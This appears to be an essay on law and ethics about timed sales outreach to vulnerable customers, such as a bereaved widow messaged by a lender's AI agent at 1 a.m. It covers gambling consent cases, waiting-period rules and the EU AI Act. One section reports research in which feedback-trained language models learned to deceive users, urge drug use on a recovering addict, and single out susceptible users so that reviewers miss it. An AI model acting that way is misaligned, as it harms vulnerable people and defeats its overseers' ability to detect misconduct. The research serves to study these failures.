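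Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had both proposed a compromise. Under it, a company that knew or should have known about a customer's addiction would have trouble proving that he consented freely. Warby rejected this too, because a court would have to investigate the state of mind of both the customer and the company, and the company might have to prove that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

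Warby did suggest two other ways to protect vulnerable customers. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not count as "unambiguous". The GDPR also requires companies to process personal data fairly, and he said it might be unfair to use someone's data if the company knew, or ought to have known, that a disability or outside circumstance was overriding that person's will or weakening their capacity to choose. These remarks were not needed for the decision, so they don't bind later courts. The law firm Lewis Silkin still warns companies that doing nothing about signs of vulnerability "could prove problematic".

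After further argument, the Court of Appeal itself decided that RTM had validly consented to direct marketing, and sent his remaining claims to a different High Court judge. In *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, Lopez (2026), whose law firm represented Sky Betting, expects the trial of those claims to test how far the fairness rule protects vulnerable customers. The trial may not do so, because RTM's complaints of unfairness, as the judgment describes them, concern the company's privacy notices rather than what it knew about his gambling. He would probably have to change his case to rely on Warby's suggestion.

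The appeal court's ruling may be overturned too. On 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal. The court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists one issue about whether consent is purely objective and two about procedure, without indicating which of them the judges will hear.

### Agreeing before the crisis

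Maria would probably lose on consent even if the Supreme Court restored the High Court's test. Collins Rice examined RTM's condition when he clicked, and he was already gambling compulsively. Maria, let us suppose, ticked her box years ago, when her husband was alive and the bills were paid, so her consent was as free as anyone's. It remains in force until she withdraws it, which few people would think to do in the weeks after a funeral. Most customers of sellers who time their outreach are in the same position, because they agree to marketing before the life event happens.

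Warby's remark about fairness suits Maria's case better because it concerns the moment when the company uses the data. Three weeks after the death, the lender had already inferred it and used her payments to sell her a loan. Maria would still have to show that grief had compromised her ability to choose, and the evidence on that is limited.

A concession by Sky Betting's lawyer might also help Maria. Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. The lawyer accepted that a gambling company can't rely on this basis to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" about the problem. If courts took the same view of lenders and grief, a lender without valid consent would need to show what it knew about her.

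### Three kinds of knowledge

A company has actual knowledge of a fact when someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knows it. It has constructive knowledge when it should have known, because the fact was in front of it or reasonable enquiries would have revealed it. In *The Star Sea*, a 2001 shipping case, the House of Lords treated deliberate ignorance, or "blind-eye knowledge", as equivalent to actual knowledge. This required someone to have a real suspicion and decide not to check it, so carelessness alone wasn't enough.

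Much depends on how readily courts find that a company ought to have known, and judges in gambling cases have been reluctant to do so. In *Gibson v Betfair*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Appeal rejected a gambler's claim because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about his problem. Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025) notes that a betting company has to intervene only if it knows or ought to know that a customer has a gambling problem.

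In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair over the death of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in April 2021. His family alleged that Betfair had encouraged him to bet and made his gambling disorder worse, which Betfair denied (Claims Journal, *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers*, 2026). Mr Justice Swift found that the evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder. He also held that a company could probably foresee psychiatric injury only if it had notice of a diagnosis, or if the customer's behaviour was so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews, 2026) summarises the ruling for the chambers of two of Betfair's barristers. Bethan Lloyd, a lawyer interviewed in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling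 operators* (Evans, 2026), thinks the case matters mainly because it narrows when a company can be held to have known.

By that standard, Maria's lender would learn almost nothing from two failed direct debits and a payment to a funeral director. But Ashton's family were claiming damages for injury, and Swift pointed out that regulators deal with a much wider range of harm. A court applying the fairness rule in data protection law, or a regulator enforcing consumer law, could reasonably expect a company to notice more. Swift also stressed how difficult it is for betting companies to identify customers at risk. That excuse is weak for a lender that has already used its own system to identify the customer and then used the result to sell to her.

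### When a model has the pattern and no employee does

These categories assume that there is a person whose knowledge can be examined. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the trades took place. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules written by a person, but the people who built a system that learned to write to Maria at 1 a.m. may never have thought about that hour.

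| What happens at the lender | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|
| An employee reads the tag "recent death" and approves the message | Actual |
| The system stores the tag and acts on it, but no employee reads it | At least constructive, since staff could have looked |
| There is no tag, and nobody investigates why 1 a.m. works | Constructive, if a careful lender would have investigated |
| An analyst suspects that the hour works on the bereaved, and a manager cancels the check | Deliberate ignorance |

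The lender can find out whom its model is selecting without understanding how the model works. In an afternoon, one analyst could take the customers who received a message at 1 a.m. and count how many had recently paid a funeral director or lost a partner's wages. Suppose 1% of all customers fit that description but 30% of the 1 a.m. group do. The system is then selecting such people at 30 times the rate expected by chance, whether or not any data field records bereavement.

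If knowledge required human awareness, a lender could protect itself by not employing that analyst. Constructive knowledge removes most of this incentive if courts expect companies to check what their systems do. The law firm Bird & Bird advises betting companies to keep clear records of their customer checks so that they can show what they knew, though these records could also show that a company never checked.

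### How models learn to single people out

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes an experiment in which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues produced something very similar to a system that finds vulnerable customers without being asked to. They trained language models to earn good ratings from users who were simulated by language models. The conversations included therapy-style chats, travel bookings and requests for advice. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst.

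The models learned to manipulate people without being told to. When a booking failed, a model might claim it had gone through. In one chat, a model told a recovering addict that he needed a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week. It gave that answer because users like him had rewarded similar ones.

In another version, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves, and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with the others. A reviewer could easily miss this. Even if the model misbehaved with every susceptible user, there would be a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong in 100 randomly chosen conversations, and a 67% chance in 20.

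Williams and his co-authors tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into the process, and they used another model as a judge to remove objectionable conversations before training. Both helped in some settings, but in others they failed or led the model to manipulate people more subtly. Standard tests for toxic and flattering replies did not reliably detect the manipulation.

The models were small, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. Later evidence supports parts of the finding. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery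 in check. Users noticed within days, but they might not have if the model had flattered only one person in fifty. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to write sales pitches that appealed to simulated customers, and found that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. They did not test whether the models treated susceptible buyers differently.

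A lender that trains its agent using completed loans as feedback rewards whatever persuades each borrower to sign, including tactics that work on only a few. After these results, the lender would struggle to argue that a careful company wouldn't have thought to check for such tactics.

### Whether exploitation needs intent

Even if Maria's lender has no idea why 1 a.m. works, it may still have exploited her, though ordinary intuitions conflict here. Someone who buys a painting cheaply from a stallholder with early dementia, and can't tell that he is ill, has profited from his illness but hasn't exploited him. She does exploit him if she finds out the next day and goes back to buy another.

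The lender's position is worse than the buyer's was on the first day. The buyer came across the stallholder by chance, whereas the lender's system kept sending messages at 1 a.m. because that hour produced more loans. If people borrowed more then because they were exhausted, their exhaustion is why the lender writes to them at that hour, even though nobody at the lender has thought about it.

However, this can't be enough to make a sale exploitative. A kiosk outside a hospital might stay open late because sales are good, and the owner might never wonder how many customers have just had bad news. Hardly anyone would object if it sells sandwiches at the normal price, because customers get something they want on fair terms. The lender's case is different because some of its customers end up with a year of costly debt that they would have refused at noon.

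Exploitation therefore seems to require an unfair gain from someone's weakness, but not an intention to make one. Wertheimer's test compares a price with the competitive price, regardless of what the seller was thinking. Intent and knowledge matter more for blame. A lender that discovers the pattern after its first campaign could owe those borrowers a refund of their interest without deserving a fine. If it then runs a second campaign unchanged, it owes the refund and deserves a fine.

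Consumer law already works partly this way. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the cable company UPC had misled a customer by giving him the wrong billing dates, even though the mistake was honest and affected only him. The EU's AI Act covers certain systems that have either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. The UCPD's rule on misfortune, however, applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune.

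The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has argued that courts can also learn something about a company's intentions from how it designs its operations. In 2024 the High Court of Australia upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct against a for-profit college that had dropped two checks protecting students from unwanted enrolments and debts. The finding did not require any manager to have wished a particular student harm. A lender that tells its agent to maximise loans and leaves out any check on who is borrowing makes a similar choice.

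### The detection dilemma

The lender has to find out which customers are bereaved to check whether its agent exploits them. If the law required every seller to avoid exploiting vulnerable people, sellers might have to look for signs of grief, illness and debt in all their customers.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by businesses, objected to the EU's planned consumer law in May 2026. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) argues that because vulnerability changes over time, companies would have to keep collecting or inferring data about people's health, finances and psychological traits. They would also have to show that they had not accidentally used that data to sell, which might discourage them from adopting technologies that hide that data. CIPL would rather have lawmakers define unfair practices and rely on existing protection for groups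 such as children.

A seller may search many customers' private data to find a few. In an invented example, a lender searches the payments of all its 100,000 customers to find the 500 who were recently bereaved. Its system detects 90% of the bereaved and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It therefore flags 450 people correctly and 1,990 by mistake, so fewer than one in five of those flagged was recently bereaved.

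The objection has less force against companies that already make such inferences. Maria's lender had inferred her husband's death in order to sell to her, so a duty to treat her decently would not have caused the intrusion. The existing protections that CIPL cites also leave gaps. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health but not bereavement or debt. RTM argued that his betting records belonged to a special category because they revealed an addiction, but a payment to a funeral director reveals somebody else's death. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using these categories to target advertisements, but a lender that messages its own customers isn't advertising on a platform.

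The simplest reply to CIPL is that the lender shouldn't use the signal at all. It could keep funeral payments and failed debits out of its marketing system, which would need less data, not more. This would stop the original message to Maria, but it might not stop a system that finds the hour by trial and error, because other records, such as a drop in grocery spending, can reveal the same thing. The lender would still need to check occasionally whom the system selects. Staff outside the sales team could check a sample of customers and delete the results afterwards. Without the signal, the lender would also be unable to tell Maria about her pension.

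Another possibility is to let the lender use the signal only to stop offering loans when its system detects a likely death. It could still send information that earns it nothing. Mistakes would matter much less, since the 1,990 people flagged in error would only miss some loan advertisements. But the lender would have a list of grieving customers that its sales staff would find valuable and that thieves could steal. A regulator would have to verify that the list never reached the sales system, which is difficult if one model handles both tasks.

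Customers can also disclose a loss themselves. In Britain, a bereaved relative can use the Death Notification Service to inform several banks at once. Disclosure means the seller doesn't have to infer the loss secretly, and it fits Warby's remark about customers who make their condition known. But it gives the newly bereaved another task, and those who are coping worst may be the least likely to do it.

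A company can follow some rules without knowing anyone's circumstances. A lender that never sends loan offers at night, for example, doesn't have to know which customers are grieving. CIPL prefers to define bad practices, which leads naturally to such rules, though its own examples are manipulative designs rather than times of day. A ban on nighttime offers would inconvenience some night-shift workers, and it would protect Maria from the 1 a.m. message but not from the same offer at noon the next day.

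## Useful contact at a hard moment, and mandatory waiting periods

Lawmakers could protect people like Maria by restricting when companies may approach them or how soon they may sign. Such rules wouldn't require finding out what her lender knew, but they could block helpful contact. Hospitals, employers and governments also often approach people at hard moments or turning points, and researchers have tested how well this works.

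### Help with smoking after a cancer diagnosis

Many smokers quit when they learn they have cancer, a time doctors call a "teachable moment". *Breast cancer diagnosis as a window of opportunity for smoking cessation* examined 736 smokers with breast cancer who had no special programme to help them stop. About a quarter quit at the time of diagnosis. Nearly half of the quitting in the five years before and after diagnosis took place in the year of diagnosis.

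Quitting early may also bring the largest benefit. *Survival Outcomes of an Early Intervention Smoking Cessation Treatment* (Cinciripini, Kypriotakis and colleagues, 2024) followed 4,526 patients who joined a free stop-smoking programme at a Texas cancer centre. Among those who joined within six months of diagnosis, a quarter of the continuing smokers died within 2.1 years, while a quarter of those who had stopped died within 3.9 years. Among patients who joined more than five years after diagnosis, quitting made no clear difference. Who quit was not random, so some of the gap may exist because healthier patients find it easier to stop.

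These studies show that a diagnosis is a good time to quit, but they don't show that contacting people then makes more of them quit. *Helping cancer patients quit smoking using brief advice based on risk communication* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of 528 smokers with cancer. Six months later, 15.7% of those who received a nurse's advice were not smoking, compared with 16.5% of those who received standard care. Counselling in hospital has a mixed record. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* describes a review in which 14 of 340 publications met quality standards, and eight of those 14 found no benefit. One successful trial gave patients free medication and kept phoning them for three months after they went home.

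The amount of help seems to matter more than the timing of the message. *Cost-effectiveness of Implementing Smoking Cessation Interventions for Patients With Cancer* describes a trial in which recently diagnosed patients received either up to four counselling calls or up to 11 calls and free medication. Elyse Park and colleagues reported in 2020 that 34.5% of the patients who got the extra calls and medication had quit after six months, compared with 21.5% of the others. Both groups heard from the hospital soon after diagnosis, so timing can't explain the difference.

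Cancer survivors interviewed for *Formerly Smoking and Currently Smoking Cancer Survivors’ View on Smoking Cessation* thought the period right after diagnosis was the wrong time to urge them to quit, and only those who had already quit saw it as an opportunity. In *An Implementation Trial to Improve Tobacco Treatment for Cancer Patients*, 90 of 545 eligible patients accepted an offer of help. The case for offering help early rests much more on the harm of smoking for longer than on evidence that patients are easier to persuade then.

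### Fresh starts, phone prompts and benefit letters

Happier occasions can also prompt people to change. In *The Fresh Start Effect*, Dai, Milkman and Riis (2014) found that Americans search Google for "diet" more often at the start of a week (by 14.4%), a month (3.7%) or a year (82.1%), and after public holidays (10.2%). Searches for "news", "weather", "laundry" and "gardening" did not follow this pattern. Students also went to the gym more after such dates. Dai and colleagues suggest that a new period makes people feel separate from their past failures and encourages them to think about their lives as a whole. If so, people reflect more at these moments, whereas critics suspect that Maria reflects less at 1 a.m.

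The effect is harder to use than to observe. For *Using fresh starts to nudge increased retirement savings*, Beshears, Dai and colleagues (2021) wrote to 6,082 university employees, offering to raise their pension contributions immediately or later. Some letters described the later date as following the person's birthday or the first day of spring, while others gave only the delay, such as two months. The fresh-start letters led to roughly 25% more saving over eight months. Linking the date to Thanksgiving or Valentine's Day had no such benefit, and even New Year drew little response, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Viewing Retirement Saving as a Fresh Start*.

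The 25% figure also overstates how well the method works. In an earlier paper, Beshears, Dai and colleagues (2017) reported that adding an ordinary "later" option lowered savings, because some people chose it instead of acting now. Calling the later date a fresh start only made up for that loss. An earlier mailing that used fresh starts to encourage people to take their medication had no detectable effect. Sellers can use the same dates, since people who resolve to exercise also buy gym memberships. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that American gym members on monthly contracts paid more than $17 per visit when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit.

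Phones can time a message much more precisely. In 2014, David Gustafson and colleagues reported a trial with 349 people leaving residential treatment for alcohol dependence. Half received an app that could warn them when they came near a place where they used to drink. That group reported 1.39 days of risky drinking a month, compared with 2.75 in the other group. The app had many other features, so the warnings may explain only part of the difference. In a smaller trial published in 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues isolated the effect of individual prompts by using an app that, several times a day, randomly either sent or withheld a suggestion for some activity. Suggestions to walk raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 24%, but the benefit faded over six weeks.

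Official letters can help after a job loss. In 2018, Andrew Barr and Sarah Turner estimated that letters telling Americans on unemployment benefit that they might qualify for a federal college grant raised enrolment by four percentage points, or about 40%. Vatterott's recruiters also looked for people who had just suffered a setback, but the officials who sent these letters earned nothing when someone enrolled. The letters could still lead to a bad outcome, since a recipient could have spent the grant at a college like Vatterott.

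Researchers seem not to have published a similar test of letters sent after a death, but a late letter could cost the recipient money. In Britain, a widow who claims Bereavement Support Payment more than three months after her husband's death loses some of the monthly payments.

### Why the loan is different

The hospital, the unemployment office and the sender of a pension notice gain little or nothing if the recipient accepts, whereas Maria's lender earns interest. A smoker with cancer could lose years of life by waiting, and a widow could lose part of her pension, but Maria would lose almost nothing if the loan offer arrived at noon. A patient can also leave a stop-smoking programme at any time. In the EU and the UK, Maria can usually withdraw from a loan within 14 days, but she has to return the money, which she may already have spent on bills.

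These differences don't always support the same conclusion. A lawyer who writes to someone injured in a crash hopes to earn a fee, but the person may badly need advice before witnesses forget what they saw. American courts have spent decades deciding how soon lawyers may contact such people, and their rulings are the most developed body of law on the timing of a sales approach.

### Lawyers at the bedside and in the mail

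In February 1974, an Ohio lawyer named Albert Ohralik heard that Carol McClintock, an 18-year-old he knew slightly, had been hurt in a car crash. He found her in traction in hospital and offered to represent her. Two days later she signed a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered. He also went uninvited to the home of her injured passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, on the day she left hospital. He told her she might be able to claim on the McClintocks' insurance and secretly recorded her saying "O.K." when he offered to act for her. Both young women later tried to dismiss him. He sued Carol, who paid him $4,166.66 of the $12,500 she recovered to settle.

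Ohio suspended him indefinitely, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the punishment in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978). The Court held that the state didn't have to prove he had harmed either woman, because it could forbid an approach likely to cause harm. A lawyer at the bedside can demand an answer before the patient has compared alternatives or talked to anyone, and often nobody else witnesses the conversation. The Ohio rule allowed lawyers to tell accident victims about their rights but barred them from accepting paid work as a result.

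Ten years later, a Kentucky lawyer wanted to write to people whose lenders had begun foreclosing on their homes. His letter warned that they might lose their home and urged them to "Call NOW, don't wait." Kentucky's courts banned all letters of this kind because such people might be too overwhelmed to judge well. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the ban in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988). The majority reasoned that someone facing foreclosure is just as overwhelmed when reading a newspaper advertisement, which the state could not ban. Their test was whether the form of contact let the lawyer exploit that state of mind, and they noted that a reader can put a letter aside. They added that a state can't ban truthful speech "merely because it is more efficient".

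That is a strong argument for Maria's lender, because she can also ignore its first message. But once she replies, the lender's agent can answer each objection and ask for a decision, much as Ohralik could. An AI conversation does leave a transcript, which regulators can check more easily than what a lawyer said in a hospital room.

### Florida's 30-day ban

American governments may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful service if they meet the test from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The restriction must directly advance a substantial government interest and fit that interest reasonably well, without blocking far more speech than necessary.

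Florida's rule, adopted in 1990, barred lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives seeking injury or wrongful-death work until 30 days after the accident. The Florida Bar defended it with a 106-page summary of a two-year study. Florida lawyers were sending 700,000 letters a year to potential clients, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In one survey, 54% of the public said that contacting people about accidents violated their privacy. Among people who had received lawyers' letters, 45% thought the letters were designed to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people", and 27% thought less of the legal system as a result. One man complained that a lawyer had written to his mother three days after his father's funeral.

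In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 30-day ban by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor, who had dissented in *Shapero*, wrote for the majority. She distinguished that case because Kentucky had banned targeted letters at any time and had offered no evidence of harm. In Florida, she reasoned, the injury came from confronting people with their loss "while wounds are still open", and throwing the letter away could not undo it. The majority also noted that victims could still find lawyers through the phone book and general advertising, and that nobody had found a case in which the wait had harmed someone.

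Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought the evidence was poor. The summary contained no actual surveys and little about how the researchers had chosen people to question, and only two pages described a study of what Floridians thought of such letters. When the judges asked the Bar's lawyer what a typical victim received in the mail, he didn't know. Kennedy also objected that the government usually can't suppress speech just because it offends people, and that insurers could still visit victims and offer them settlements. He thought the ban would most hurt people with little education or English, since they were the least likely to find a lawyer on their own.

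Kennedy was right that the evidence was limited. The surveys showed that people disliked the letters, but nobody had compared the choices of victims who hired a lawyer in the first month with those of victims who hired one later. The case therefore gives much stronger support for a waiting period as protection from intrusion than as protection from bad decisions. A state that wanted to ban loan offers to the newly bereaved would have to collect its own evidence and could not rely on the Bar's interest in its profession's reputation. The ban might also face a stricter test. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to market drugs to those doctors, because the law singled out marketing and marketers.

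In 1996 Congress banned unsolicited contact about a possible lawsuit for 30 days after an air crash, and in 2000 it extended the ban to 45 days, according to the amendment history of the U.S. Code's *Assistance to passengers involved in aircraft accidents and families of such passengers*. The ban applies to lawyers and to "any potential party to the litigation", which includes the airline. The U.S. Code's equivalent for rail accidents also bars early settlement offers. These laws avoid the imbalance that Kennedy criticised because they restrict both sides. After a fatal air crash, the government must also appoint someone to help the families and choose a non-profit organisation to support them.

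The air-crash rule appears to work reasonably well. *The No Solicitation Rule in the Internet Age*, an article by Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, reports that lawyers have paid fines for breaking the rule even when they claimed not to know about it. But a crash is public and has a known date, which makes violations much easier for a regulator to notice than a lender's message to one widow.

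### Banning contact, delaying the signature or allowing cancellation

Some purchases, such as funerals, can't wait 30 days, so the FTC's Funeral Rule, in force since 1984, regulates information instead. Funeral directors in the United States must give prices over the phone and hand a price list to anyone who asks about arrangements in person. They must let customers buy only the items they want, and they may not claim that the law requires embalming when it doesn't. Still, when FTC staff posing as customers phoned more than 250 funeral homes in 2023, they found problems at 39. A similar rule wouldn't help Maria much, since her lender already tells her the price.

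A right to cancel lets people buy immediately and change their minds later. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives Americans three business days to cancel many purchases made at home from a visiting salesperson. Few people seem to use such rights. In 2014, the law professor Jeff Sovern reported on a survey of American businesses that had to offer them. Most said their customers rarely or never cancelled. Some customers who didn't cancel were presumably satisfied, but others may have forgotten they could or found it awkward to admit a mistake.

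The third option is a delay before signing, such as the seven-day gap that Compass Banca refused to introduce. Britain has tried this with insurance that car dealers sell to cover the difference between a car's price and what an ordinary insurer would pay if the car were written off. Since 2015, dealers have had to wait at least two clear days between explaining the policy and selling it, though a customer who asks can buy it the next day. The Financial Conduct Authority estimated in 2018 that the delay had reduced dealers' sales by roughly a fifth. It's hard to know how many of the lost sales would have been good for the customer.

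A customer who does nothing ends up without the loan under a mandatory delay, but keeps it under a right to cancel. In the invented figures, 30 of the 50 people who borrow after the 1 a.m. message would have refused at noon. If the lender had to wait until the next afternoon for a signature, and those 30 then decided as they would have at noon, none of them would borrow. If they could only cancel, and one in ten did so, 27 would still have the loan. The real difference would probably be smaller, because some people who said yes at night would feel committed the next day.

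| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost | Effect on Maria | Effect on the pension notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales contact for 30 days after a death | Both the intrusion and the sale | Some people miss a useful offer | Stops the message in week three, but not in week five | None, if the rule covers only selling |
| A day's delay before signing | Decisions made in one sitting | People in a hurry have to wait | She still gets the message, but decides after some sleep | None, since she isn't buying anything |
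| 14 days to cancel | Being stuck with a regretted purchase | The customer has to notice and act | Helps only if she can return the money | None |

For Maria, the delay looks like the best of the three. It deals with the hour, which seems to have changed her decision, and the lender doesn't need to know that anyone has died. As a rule about contracts, it should also be easier to defend in the United States than a ban on contact, which restricts speech directly. But it doesn't prevent the distress of receiving a loan offer three weeks after a funeral. Only a ban on contact does that, and a lender can't reliably obey one unless it knows who has been bereaved. Thirty days is also arbitrary, since nobody has shown that grief stops affecting borrowing after a month.

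### People who can't wait

The most serious objection to waiting periods is that they delay help for people who need it immediately. If Maria's electricity company is about to cut off her power, a loan tomorrow may be too late. A ban on all loan offers could also stop a credit union from telling her about a cheaper loan, leaving her to pay overdraft fees she could have avoided.

A rule that applies only when the seller makes first contact avoids much of this harm. Maria could still apply for a loan at any hour, and the lender could answer her. The judges in *Ohralik* pointed out that people who seek out a lawyer have chosen the time and had a chance to talk to their family first. They also quoted the National Consumer Law Center's complaint that door-to-door selling takes away the buyer's decision about "when, where, and how he will present himself to the marketplace", a decision that timed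 outreach also takes away.

The people Kennedy worried about never ask for help because they don't know it exists. For them, lawmakers could follow Ohio's rule and let companies pass on information as long as they don't profit from it. The lender could tell Maria about her pension or a free debt adviser the day after the funeral, but could not use that message to start selling her a loan.

Lawmakers could also let customers waive the delay in an emergency, but a skilled sales agent could probably talk Maria into declaring one. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule guards against this by allowing a waiver only if the customer contacted the seller first and describes the emergency in a statement they write by hand and sign.

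## The EU AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

A waiting period protects customers without anyone having to decide whether a seller manipulated them. EU lawmakers have also tried to ban manipulation and exploitation directly. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, already bans both when an AI system causes significant harm. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, but it would replace the UCPD and add rules on website design, personalised advertising, prices and AI agents.

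### The AI Act's two bans

Two bans in Article 5(1) of the AI Act could apply to Maria's lender. They cover anyone who sells or uses an AI system that meets every condition in one of these columns:

| Element | Point (a), manipulation | Point (b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
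| Objective or effect | Material distortion of behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Material distortion of behaviour |
| Harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to a person or a group | Significant harm to a person |

Because a distorting effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the lender meant to distort anyone's decision. According to the preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm either.

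In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on these bans, which don't bind courts. They describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors that make people easier to influence. An hour at which a bereaved customer is least able to think about interest rates would be such a factor. The guidelines also cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for example because those techniques earned good feedback. The ban could therefore apply to the lender even in the variant where nobody knows why 1 a.m. works. But the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, and a court could give it more weight than the Commission does.

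The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction combines the hidden-influence account with Calo's concern about sellers whose interests diverge from their customers'. Maria's message is accurate, but it doesn't mention why it came at 1 a.m., and the lender gains from what she pays.

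The preamble accepts common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws, so the lender's strong position under the UCPD would help it here too. Under the guidelines, advertisements tailored to people's preferences are not manipulative in themselves. At the other extreme, the guidelines give the example of an algorithm that finds people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. Much of that example fits Maria, whose lender saw two failed payments and offered her a costly loan, though the lender would dispute that the loan was predatory.

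### Whether grief is a "social or economic situation"

The preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines also include some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment and over-indebtedness. But they exclude "grievances or loneliness", because anyone may experience these and they are not socially or economically specific. "Grievances" is an odd word there and may be a slip for "grief". Either way, by the same reasoning, bereavement alone does not qualify, and divorce probably doesn't either.

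The reasoning isn't entirely convincing, since anyone can lose a job too. It makes more sense as a distinction between an emotional state and a change in someone's circumstances. A divorce that leaves someone unable to pay the rent would then count because of the unaffordable rent, and Maria would count because of her unpaid bills and the loss of her husband's wages.

That creates a problem for her under point (b). The lender chose her because of her debts, but they don't explain why more people borrow at night. If the extra loans come from grief and exhaustion, the lender exploited a weakness that the article doesn't list. Her lawyers could answer that money worries are part of what keeps her awake, so her exhaustion is "due to" her economic situation. They wouldn't need this argument under point (a), which has no list of vulnerabilities, and the guidelines say that exploiting grievances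 or loneliness may fall under it.

Harm is the harder element to prove under both points. The relevant factors in the guidelines are how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. A year of costly debt might be significant harm for a widow who is already behind on her bills, but less so for someone who can repay early. Point (a) mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could also add up the losses of everyone who borrowed because of the timing. Group harm would be easier to prove if the lender had used the system for several years. The noon mailing and the pension message would probably not breach either ban.

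The bans have applied since February 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Lawmakers also amended the Act that summer. The changes are meant to simplify compliance while keeping the main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, approved them at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

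The amendment also added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The bans on manipulation and exploitation carry the same maximum fine.

### A wider definition of vulnerability

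The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry over the substance of the UCPD, including its general ban on unfair practices and its rules on aggressive ones. Maria would therefore still have difficulty proving "pressure". The main change that would help her is in Article 5(3), the rule for vulnerable groups.

As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, the new version of Article 5(3) replaces infirmity with disability in the UCPD's list of causes of vulnerability and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took those words from the UCPD's list of factors for judging aggressive practices, where they matter only if the trader also used harassment, coercion or undue influence. In Article 5(3), they would help decide whose perspective a court adopts, whether or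 not the trader applied any pressure.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the draft's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which they see as one of several places where it writes existing interpretations into law. Maria's lawyers would no longer have to argue that grief is an infirmity or that the old list was open-ended. Sibony and colleagues also call the proposal's title a misnomer, because the regulation would cover offline selling too. It would therefore apply to a salesman who reads death notices and phones widows.

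The digital-rights network EDRi is less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by one of its policy advisers, discusses the new test under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The article describes online vulnerability as situational, citing financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness. Several of these might not be grave enough to pass the test. A recent death would surely pass and a painful divorce often would, but a customer who is only tired and lonely at 1 a.m. might not.

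This kind of threshold is reasonable for advertising that reaches everybody, since some readers of any advertisement are tired. It is harder to defend when a seller's system has picked out the tired readers. For them, the separate rule on targeted groups matters more, because it doesn't require vulnerability. The lender would still argue about how to define the group.

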